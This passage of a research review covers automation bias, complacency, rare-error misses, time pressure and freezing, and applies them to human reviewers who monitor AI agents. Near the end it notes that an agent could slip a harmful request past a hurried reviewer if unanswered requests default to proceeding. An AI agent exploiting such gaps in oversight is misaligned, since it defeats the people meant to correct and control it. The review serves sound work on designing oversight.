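*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine caught a constant share were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied.

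The groups with constant reliability included people whose automation was always poor, so good automation alone cannot explain the result. Because reliability changed for the other participants, they may have stayed aware that the routine could fail.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This finding supports the argument in Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. People attend to the tasks that visibly need it, and they give the automated task little attention because it has seldom needed any. In the chemical-plant experiments described earlier, people likewise checked alarms until they had a third task.

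On this account, a developer who only watches a coding agent should catch more of its errors than one who is also writing code. But most people use an agent so they can do something else.

### How much checking is enough

Someone who divides their time sensibly among several tasks will check a reliable system only now and then, and will miss some of its failures. Moray and Inagaki raised this objection to research on complacency in 2000, arguing that a missed failure does not prove a person was complacent. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have checked the system and find that they checked it less often.

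A simple model gives such a standard. Suppose a system fails λ times an hour on average, each failure costs *h* for every hour that it goes unnoticed, and a check costs *c* and always reveals a failure. If someone checks every *T* hours, a failure goes unnoticed for half that interval on average, so:

cost per hour = *c* ÷ *T* + λ × *h* × *T* ÷ 2

The cost is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* ÷ (λ × *h*))

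If a check takes half a minute, the system fails once in 100 hours, and an hour of unnoticed failure does as much harm as losing an hour's work, the best interval between checks is about 77 minutes. If the system failed only once in 1,000 hours, the best interval would be about four hours. Checking every four hours is too seldom for the first system but about right for the second. A two-hour delay in noticing a failure therefore does not by itself show that the person checked too seldom.

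The model also shows how harmful an unnoticed failure must be to justify frequent checks. If an hour of unnoticed failure did 100 times as much harm, the first system would need checking about every eight minutes.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets a standard of this kind for a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, the best strategy doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas the formula above gives fewer checks for more reliable systems. Both can be right, because if a failure can be caught only within seconds, a person has to check at least that often, however rare failures are.

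An analysis of earlier experiments using the sampling model found that people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor it less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse as their confidence grew. They may therefore have missed errors for another reason, such as still learning how to divide their attention.

### Rare errors

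People can also miss a problem while looking straight at it, especially if problems are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that a display contained no tool.

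This experiment involved no automation, so trust in a machine played no part. A reliable system may therefore make reviewers worse at finding its errors just by making few of them. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect.

The effect also applies to each type of target separately. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of game players' searches for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. By analogy, a reviewer who reliably finds ordinary bugs in an agent's code might still miss deliberate sabotage.

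One explanation is that people who seldom find a target demand more evidence before they report one. That can be reasonable, since a doubtful shape is probably harmless when targets are rare. In 1,000 of Wolfe and colleagues' displays, people would miss about 35 tools if 500 displays contained one, and about 3 if only 10 did. About 6.5% of the displays they passed as clear would contain a tool in the first case, and about 0.3% in the second. When targets are rare, a reviewer's "all clear" is therefore more reliable on average, but each target is about four times as likely to be missed. The higher miss rate matters more for a reviewer who is there to stop one disastrous action.

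Hurry may partly explain why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Letting people correct their last answer removed this effect in some simple searches, but not in searches of realistic X-ray images of luggage. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, even novices did not miss a larger share of lesions when lesions were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

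*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. The failure of pairing suggests that a second reviewer may help less than expected, at least when the two work together.

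If a company tested its reviewers on transcripts of which half were harmful, it would probably overestimate the share of harmful transcripts they catch in ordinary work, where harm is rarer. Such a test set overstates a monitor's PPV for the same reason.

### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch studied commission errors with the kind of simulated life-support system that the Berlin sleep-loss experiment used. In the first experiment, 14 of 56 engineering students identified the faults and ordered the repairs unaided. The other 42 had an automated aid, which did a different amount of the work in each of three groups:

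- It gave a diagnosis.
- It gave a diagnosis and recommended actions.
- It gave a diagnosis and recommended actions, then carried them out once the student confirmed.

The students had trained for most of a day. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

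Eighteen of the 42 students who worked with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked without one identified the same fault correctly. The share who followed the wrong diagnosis was 43% when the aid only diagnosed, 50% when it also recommended actions and 36% when it carried them out, with no significant difference between these groups.

Manzey and colleagues use "degree of automation" to mean how much of the work the aid takes over. Students whose aid had the highest degree of automation ordered the right repair in about 21 seconds, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two groups, but they tended to skip the most laborious checks, which required intervening in the system. When the researchers took the aid away, these students were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range than they had been at the start, while the other two groups had improved considerably.

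Other research suggests that the degree of automation affects commission errors as well. In Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 study, pilots used an aid for dealing with ice in flight. Wrong advice hurt performance more when the aid recommended a response than when it only described where the ice was. The life-support experiment had 14 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

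More surprisingly, 11 of the 18 students who missed the error had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was false. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis.

The second experiment used 88 new students and only the most automated aid to test whether such students had taken in what they looked at. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid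 and followed it anyway.

Manzey and colleagues describe this as looking but not seeing. The numbers are small, but they matter for anyone who audits reviewers. Even when a log shows that a reviewer opened a transcript and scrolled to the end, as these students opened their readings, the reviewer may have absorbed nothing that contradicted the monitor.

### What experience with failures changes

The second experiment also varied the students' experience with the aid. Half of them saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one.

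| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early failure cut the error rate by about three-quarters. Students who had seen one looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the rest. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it went on working, but they kept checking. (Whether employers should show people such failures in training is a question for later.)

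Errors did not become more common after a longer run of correct diagnoses, which counts against the idea that complacency builds up as a system performs well. But the groups were small, and the longest session included only two hours of work. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that these effects usually develop over months and years outside the laboratory.

The experiments also do not show that people would be better off without the aid. In the first one, students with an aid correctly identified about 100% of the faults when the aid was right and 57% when it was wrong, or about 98% of the 19 faults overall. Students without an aid identified about 91%. At those rates, an aid would produce more correct diagnoses than no aid until it was wrong about one time in five. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. An aid that was wrong mainly about the most dangerous faults could do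 more harm than good while still raising the average.

### Adviser or trigger

People may be influenced more by an aid when it is more reliable. In *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023), participants judged whether aircraft were on course to come too close to each other, with advice from an aid that was right either 75% or 95% of the time. With either aid, participants were more accurate than without one when the advice was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. The more reliable aid had the larger effect, and participants trusted it more. They took longer to overrule wrong advice than to judge matching cases without an aid.

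Loft fitted a model to the answers and response times. In such models, a person gathers evidence for "conflict" and for "no conflict" at the same time, and answers when either total reaches a threshold. Participants treated the 75% aid mainly as an adviser, without counting its advice directly as evidence. With the 95% aid, the advice added to the total, so it worked more like a trigger for the response.

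Suppose, for example, that two aircraft are safely apart, and that each second the radar picture adds three units of evidence for "no conflict" and one for "conflict". If a wrong alert adds one unit a second to "conflict", the right answer still reaches the threshold first. If it adds three, "conflict" gains four units a second to three for "no conflict", so the wrong answer reaches the threshold first, even though the radar picture is the same.

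Giving a reliable aid this much influence can be rational. Consider a controller who is right 90% of the time and disagrees with an aid that is right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the aid is right is:

(0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 68%

With the 75% aid, the same calculation gives 25%, so the controller should overrule it. However, an organisation usually employs the controller to catch the aid's mistakes, and a controller who defers whenever the odds favour the aid will catch none of them. Deferring makes sense only when the person has no decisive way to check the aid. The students in Berlin had one, because the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis, so their errors cannot be excused as a sensible response to the odds.

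### People checking the work of AI systems

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment on reviewing AI suggestions, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites it. The 2,784 participants, all in the United States, each saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse-gas figure "according to the AI", which they had to accept or reject. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures by hand to control the errors.

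Participants with favourable views of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate than sceptics. But Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on the last seven tables, where four of the seven figures were wrong. Rejecting every figure would have scored 57% and accepting every figure 43%, so the design favoured people inclined to reject. Sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures. With a system that was right 95% of the time, this habit might have caused more errors than it prevented. Beck and colleagues had attitude scores for fewer than half of the participants, and the link between attitude and accuracy is only a correlation.

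Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected figures less often, which Beck and colleagues describe as a cognitive shortcut. They accepted more wrong figures but also more right ones, and their accuracy was no lower than that of the other participants (68% against 66%). Whether requiring such extra effort does harm depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong figure than to change a right one.

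Participants who saw three wrong figures at the start did no better afterwards than those who saw three right ones. An early failure did help the Berlin students in the life-support experiment, but they had a warning light that stayed red after a wrong repair, whereas participants who failed to notice that the first three figures were wrong learned nothing from them.

Participants missed many of the errors because they lacked the knowledge to spot them. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Paying closer attention would not have helped someone who did not understand those rules. The same problem will arise wherever checking an AI system's work requires knowledge the reviewer lacks.

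*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. The survey attributes this difference to online workers having little incentive to review carefully. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, however, a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, although it was only £0.75. Familiarity with the work may matter more than pay.

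Hiding an AI system's doubtful predictions can prevent commission errors but cause omission errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) tested this with clinicians, who each judged three cases alone and then six with AI predictions. Half of them saw every prediction, and the others did not see the doubtful ones. The false negatives may have increased because clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

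In programming, a passing test can have the same effect as a monitor's silence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recreates this situation by having people use a coding agent to write short Python functions. Some functions are correct, some have a blatant defect, and others have a silent defect. Those with a silent defect pass all the visible checks but break a less obvious requirement or fail on unusual input. Participants can run the code on their own inputs, which is the surest way to find a silent defect. Faults are much more common in a study like this than in everyday work, and the rarity effect suggests that reviewers would miss a larger share of them on the job.

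### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

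The Act as passed in 2024 applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. A company should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to it.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a human overseer must catch. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The students in Berlin were explicitly warned that the aid could be wrong, but 18 of 42 still followed its first wrong diagnosis.

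## Deciding under a deadline

Under Article 14 an overseer must be able to override a system, but deciding whether to do so takes time, and the overseer may have very little. An airport screener has a few seconds for each bag. A reviewer watching an AI agent may have a few minutes before the agent does something that nobody can undo.

Time pressure means having too little time for the decision at hand, whereas a heavy workload means having too many decisions or tasks. A screener who must judge a single bag in five seconds is under time pressure without a heavy workload, while someone with 300 forms to check and no due date has a heavy workload without time pressure. In most jobs a heavy workload creates time pressure, because people must divide a fixed number of hours among their cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on checking AI output, cites a study of patent examiners, who get less time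 for each application after a promotion. Once promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. A promotion may change other parts of the job too, but this pattern is what we would expect if hurried reviewers approve when in doubt.

### Trading accuracy for speed

Most experiments separate time pressure from workload by limiting the time for each decision. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Without a limit, they typically took 1.19 seconds and were right 86.8% of the time. The researchers then set a limit of 1.4 seconds and penalized a missed deadline ten times as heavily as a wrong answer. People almost never missed the deadline, but they typically answered in 0.70 seconds, half the time allowed, and their accuracy fell to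 77.8%.

Psychologists explain this trade-off with evidence-accumulation models like the one that Loft fitted to judgements about aircraft. In these models, lowering the threshold of evidence needed for a decision makes answers faster but less accurate. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, explain that the best strategy is to lower the threshold as the deadline approaches, so the slowest answers rest on the least evidence. People should start lowering it earlier if the deadline is short or they are unsure when it falls.

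A lower threshold also gives more weight to anything that favoured one answer from the start. Suppose each glance at a case points to the right answer two times out of three, and a person decides once the glances for one answer outnumber those for the other by a set margin. Suppose the person also counts a machine's advice as the first glance.

| Margin the person requires | Average glances without advice | Right without advice | Right after correct advice | Right after wrong advice |
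|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 11 | 94% | 97% | 88% |
| 2 | about 4 | 80% | 93% | 53% |

Wrong advice lowers the careful person's accuracy by 6 percentage points and the hurried person's by 27. Correct advice also helps the hurried person more. In both rows the advice counts as much as a single glance, so time pressure can make people more swayed by a machine even if they don't trust it any more. If the advice is right 90% of the time, the hurried person is right about 89% of the time, slightly less often than the machine alone.

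Expectations can bias people toward one answer in the same way. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Weapons, when present, were in the same quarter of the image 70% of the time. With ten seconds per bag, people found weapons equally well in any location. With five seconds, they did 4.8 percentage points better when the weapon was in its usual place. A hurried reviewer who expects trouble in an agent's shell commands may likewise overlook it in a file the agent wrote.

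### Whether hurried people follow automation more

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, summarise a similar experiment by Rice and Keller. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while hurried people followed it and did at least as well. Tunstall and Rice found a smaller benefit from time pressure when the targets were easy to see. Rice and colleagues suggest using time pressure to make people use reliable aids, but people who follow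 an aid because they have no time to look cannot catch its mistakes.

Other researchers found weaker effects or none. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, had people match missiles to missions. Participants used the automation more often as time ran short, but how they went about the problem did not change significantly. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave 36 military cadets and officers 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether a drone should attack. Neither the time limit nor AI advice significantly changed how often they attacked, but both made them feel slightly less responsible for the decision.

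In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people searched simulated medical images for target letters. Time pressure made them worse when they worked alone but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They also searched less of the image under time pressure and when they had the aid, which suggests they accepted its advice without checking it thoroughly. Even so, people using the aid always did worse than the aid alone.

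The same two psychologists had earlier given people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage, either unaided or with an aid of high or low reliability. In one experiment, people got the aid's advice before they looked at the image, and time pressure harmed performance with or without the aid. In the other, they got the advice after looking, and time pressure harmed only those who worked unaided. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, although Rice and colleagues found that it did with reliable aids. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

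Rieger and colleagues likewise found no sign that the novices in their luggage experiment depended more on the aid under time pressure. Accuracy fell from 90.4% with ten seconds per bag to 83.7% with five, mostly because participants missed more weapons. The aid was right 85% of the time, and people were slightly more accurate without it (88.3% against 86.3%), so they had good reason not to follow it more closely.

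### Whether explaining the advice helps

A hurried person might check advice faster if the aid showed how it had reached its conclusion. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice, with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. More explanation made their decisions more accurate, but the 12-second limit still hurt their performance even with the full explanation.

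Supervisors need time to understand an explanation, and a deadline cuts that time too. Hossain and colleagues found that people needed about twice as long to answer fuller approval prompts. An organisation that adds explanations to its alerts without allowing more time for each alert may gain less than it expects.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most of these experiments used novices. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) studied 28 pathology experts, over half of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Doctors need this figure because some genetic tests work only if enough of the sample is tumour (at least 25% for direct DNA sequencing).

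Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an estimate from an AI program. In each round, ten of the images had a ten-second countdown. The program was real, and it was very accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the rest.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
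| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct first judgements overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = fully adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI made the experts more accurate on average and seems to have offset much of the harm from the time limit. But experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% line in 67 of the 560 judgements they made with its help, and 38 of those switches turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

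The 7% is a share of all the judgements experts made with the AI, including the many where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. The risk when wrong advice contradicts a correct expert must therefore be higher. But the experts had made their first judgements two weeks earlier and would have changed some of them anyway. Since nobody judged the images twice without AI, the experiment cannot show how many of the 38 reversals the AI caused.

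The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, though with only 19 in each condition the study could have missed a moderate difference. The rise in reliance was statistically significant. Errors were larger under the limit, but Rosbach and colleagues did not test that difference for significance, and errors varied so widely among the 19 cases in each condition that the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance.

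More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a drop of 0.06 in the reliance score, about the same size as the increase under the time limit.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure reliance. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants said whether the two photographs showed the same person, saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again. They changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after two seconds of viewing and on 14.8% after ten.

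But people who saw the faces for only two seconds gave worse first answers, so they had more reason to change them. The published averages imply that about 37% of first answers were wrong after two seconds and about 32% after ten. For every wrong first answer, people changed 0.48 answers after two seconds and 0.46 after ten. Worse first answers can therefore explain nearly all of the extra changes, without any greater willingness to defer to the system.

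Wrong advice is a better test of whether people defer too much. When the system was wrong, it reduced people's accuracy by 44% after two seconds of viewing and by 31% after ten. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to tell whether viewing time mattered. Confidence made a clearer difference. People switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time when they had been guessing and 6.7% of the time when they had been definite. This fits the accumulation model, in which advice counts for more when a person has little other evidence.

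Following an aid more under time pressure improves results when the aid is better than the person, as with the reliable aid that Rice and colleagues tested. People do well to resist a worse aid, as Rieger and colleagues' novices did.

The limits also differ in severity. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier experiments, including those by Rice, used much stricter limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the faces disappeared but people had unlimited time to answer, so they could still weigh the advice. None of these limits closely resembles the pressure of a full inbox. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because a clock is counting down. Hua and colleagues cite research in which one limit for a whole set of decisions did more harm than a limit on each decision.

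### Advice before or after a first judgement

The remaining difference is whether the advice comes before or after the person reaches a judgement. In the accumulation model, whichever comes first has a head start. If the judgement comes first, a lack of time makes it harder for the advice to change the person's mind.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, had people answer counting and spatial reasoning problems on their own, then see an AI suggestion and make a final decision. People were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had more time for the final decision. Cutting the time for their first look had different effects in different tasks.

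Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) compared the two orders directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In their second experiment, 316 people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the participants saw a timer that suggested 60 seconds for each alien and turned red when the time was up, though they could carry on without consequence.

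| | No timer: bad advice accepted | No timer: time per case | No timer: accuracy | Timer: bad advice accepted | Timer: time per case | Timer: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 86 s | 66% | – | 44 s | 51% |
| Advice first | 41% | 76 s | 77% | 59% | 41 s | 74% |
| Own answer first | 36% | 79 s | 79% | 44% | 55 s | 76% |

People who saw the advice before answering accepted much more bad advice with a timer than without one, while those who answered first accepted only slightly more. Overall accuracy was similar for the two orders. "Bad advice" here includes recommendations of inferior medicines, which earned half a mark if chosen.

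Whether people should see the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer therefore depends on their job. Over 100 cases with the timer, the AI would give bad advice in 40. People who saw the advice first would accept it in about 24 of those and finish all 100 cases in about 68 minutes. People who answered first would accept it in about 18 and need about 92 minutes. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, concludes from these results that showing the advice first may be better when time is short. That is reasonable for a doctor who wants to treat patients quickly and well, but a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes would accept a quarter fewer of them by taking the extra time to answer first.

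Experts who work out their own answer first may pay less attention to correct advice, even when they have plenty of time. Swaroop and colleagues cite *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinicians reading X-rays, for this concern.

In work that lasts minutes, the best point to start using a large language model also depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay from a set of documents, a task that took about 20 minutes in pilot tests. According to Fu, writing for the University of Chicago, people with 10 minutes wrote better essays if they could use a model from the start. With 30 minutes, those who had the model only at the end, or not at all, did better. People who began alone used the extra time to come up with more arguments of their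 own, while those who began with the model hardly did.

These findings are relevant to when companies show reviewers an AI program's summary of a flagged transcript. A reviewer with half an hour could read the transcript and write down a verdict before seeing the summary. One with two minutes may do better reading the summary first, if it is usually right. Researchers have not yet compared the two orders with people who review AI agents.

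People can also keep hurrying after a deadline is lifted. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without a timer. Once they had done a timed block, they worked at much the same pace without the timer. Reviewers given a quiet hour after a rush may therefore not slow down.

### When time runs out

A deadline needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer in time. In Rieger and colleagues' luggage experiment, a bag that got no answer in time counted as harmless. One participant stopped answering for harmless bags and let the time run out. Under a rule like this, any weapon that a screener fails to spot within five seconds goes through without anyone deciding to pass it.

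Weighing odds against consequences, as in the cry-wolf experiments, also gives a rule for choosing what happens to a request that nobody answers in time. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 49 of an agent's 10,000 requests, 9 of them harmful and 40 harmless. Blocking unanswered flagged requests is the better default if letting a harmful one through does more than about 4.4 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, which will usually be true. Without the classifier, a person would review all 10,000 requests, only 10 of them harmful, and blocking would be the better default only if that ratio exceeded 999. Organisations can therefore hold flagged requests when time runs out and let plainly routine ones proceed. If every unanswered request went through, an agent that made enough requests could get a harmful one past a busy reviewer.

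The default is often less visible with alerts, because the agent carries on while the reviewer reads, as it did in the OpenAI incident. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw its access to tools and roll back actions that have not yet taken full effect. A pause is especially useful under time pressure because it removes the deadline and lets the reviewer examine the record properly. A mistaken pause causes only a delay.

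Pausing a run is also justified on much weaker evidence than stopping it. With the monitor described earlier, stopping every flagged run is worthwhile only if a harmful run does more damage than 11 needless stops. If a pause does a tenth as much damage as a needless stop, pausing every flagged run is worthwhile if a harmful run does more damage than about 1.1 needless stops. This assumes that the pause comes before the harm and that the reviewer then reaches the right answer.

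*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work when agents act faster than people can follow, and may be impossible to rely on for irreversible actions. The agent would have to wait for approval before taking such an action, because a reviewer alerted afterwards can only limit the damage. Stopping an agent can also cause harm. One halted halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave them unusable, so its designers need to decide in advance where it can safely pause.

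An organisation can measure how much its deadlines reduce reviewers' accuracy. Reid and colleagues propose giving reviewers cases with known answers, or past cases that somebody judged with enough time and resources, and comparing those answers with what reviewers catch under their normal load. The comparison with past cases mixes the effect of hurry with any difference in skill between the reviewers and whoever judged those cases, unless the same reviewers also judge a matched set of cases without a deadline.

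## Freezing, startle and delay in an emergency

Deadlines make many people decide too fast, but in an emergency some respond late or not at all. Observers often say these people "froze", a word that covers at least five different things, which have different causes and are measured differently.

| Term | What happens | How researchers study it |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive freezing | In the face of a threat, the body goes still and the heart slows, usually for seconds | Platforms that record body sway, heart monitors, brain scans |
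| Startle | A sudden or intense event sets off a reflex and a burst of stress | Eye blinks, muscle movements, heart rate, questionnaires |
| Surprise | The person cannot fit an event into their understanding of the situation | Ratings, and how closely people follow a procedure |
| Passivity in disasters | A person who could escape makes no attempt to | Survivors' accounts, evacuation trials |
| Decision inertia | A person keeps deliberating although a choice is needed and possible | Interviews, simulated incidents |

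### Defensive freezing

An animal that detects a predator at a distance often stops moving while its heart slows. Gladwin, Hashemi and colleagues (2016), in *Ready and waiting*, tested whether the human version of this reaction is a helpless state or a preparation for action. Thirty students faced one of two on-screen opponents while standing on a platform that recorded their body sway. After up to 6.5 seconds, the opponent pulled out either a gun or a phone. On some trials the students also had a gun and could save themselves by firing first, while on others they were unarmed. Only one opponent's shots came with a real electric shock.

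The students' heart rate and body sway both fell more when they were armed than when they were unarmed, contrary to what we would expect if freezing were a form of helplessness. The threat of a shock lowered their heart rate further but had no clear effect on sway. The sway result is weaker than the heart rate result because it appeared only after the researchers filtered the recordings to a range of frequencies that they call exploratory. Gladwin and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which people froze more when they could not avoid an approaching threat. They suggest that those people may have been reacting to changes on the screen as the threat came nearer.

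Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, scanned the brains of 22 civilians and 54 Dutch police recruits during a similar task in which participants were always armed. Participants' hearts slowed while they waited and sped up once they had to act. Among the recruits, the threat of a shock deepened the slowing and raised activity in the midbrain, around a region that controls freezing in rats. People with more of this activity fired faster on correct trials. The correlation between activity and response time was −0.37 among the recruits and −0.43 among the civilians.

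These results count against the idea that freezing simply blocks action. They do not show that freezing made anyone faster, because the correlation compares different people. Someone who took the task more seriously might both freeze more and shoot faster. The correlation with midbrain activity was −0.37, so that activity accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in the recruits' speed.

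Threat also made people more likely to shoot the wrong person. In the experiment with students, participants shot the gunman in time on 53% of trials when they risked a shock and 41% when they did not. But they also fired at an opponent holding a phone on 24% of trials with the threat and 19% without it. The difference in wrongful shots could be chance in so small a group, but the police recruits showed the same pattern more reliably. People would behave this way if they needed less evidence before acting.

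People differ in how strongly they freeze. In *Human defensive freezing* (2021), Hashemi, Zhang and colleagues tested 419 people, most of them police recruits, and found that those with more anxious personalities reduced their body sway more under threat. Their heart rates did not slow more, so the two measures of freezing are not interchangeable. Gladwin and colleagues speculate that some people could get stuck in the preparatory state and fail to act, but their experiment did not test this.

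*Freeze for action*, a 2017 review, describes a 2007 knife attack on a Dutch police officer in a police office. She froze for a moment, then shot the man dead. She might have avoided her serious wounds by shooting immediately, but a longer pause might have left more people injured.

### Startle and surprise in the cockpit

Startle and surprise often occur together, but either can occur alone. In a doctoral thesis on airline pilots, Landman (2019) describes startle as a reflex that begins within 10 to 20 milliseconds, followed by stress if the threat seems real. Surprise is slower and comes from an event that is hard to explain. Lightning in a thunderstorm startles pilots but doesn't surprise them much. An autopilot that quietly does something baffling only surprises them.

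Surprise seems to be a more common problem than startle, or at least pilots name it more often. Among American incident reports from 1994 to 2013, 902 involved surprise and 134 startle, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*.

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) explains poor responses to unexpected events using "frames", the learned knowledge structures pilots use to interpret what they see. When an event does not fit the current frame, the pilot has to find or build another, which takes effort and is harder under stress. On this account, a pilot who responds badly may be acting promptly on a mistaken understanding of the situation.

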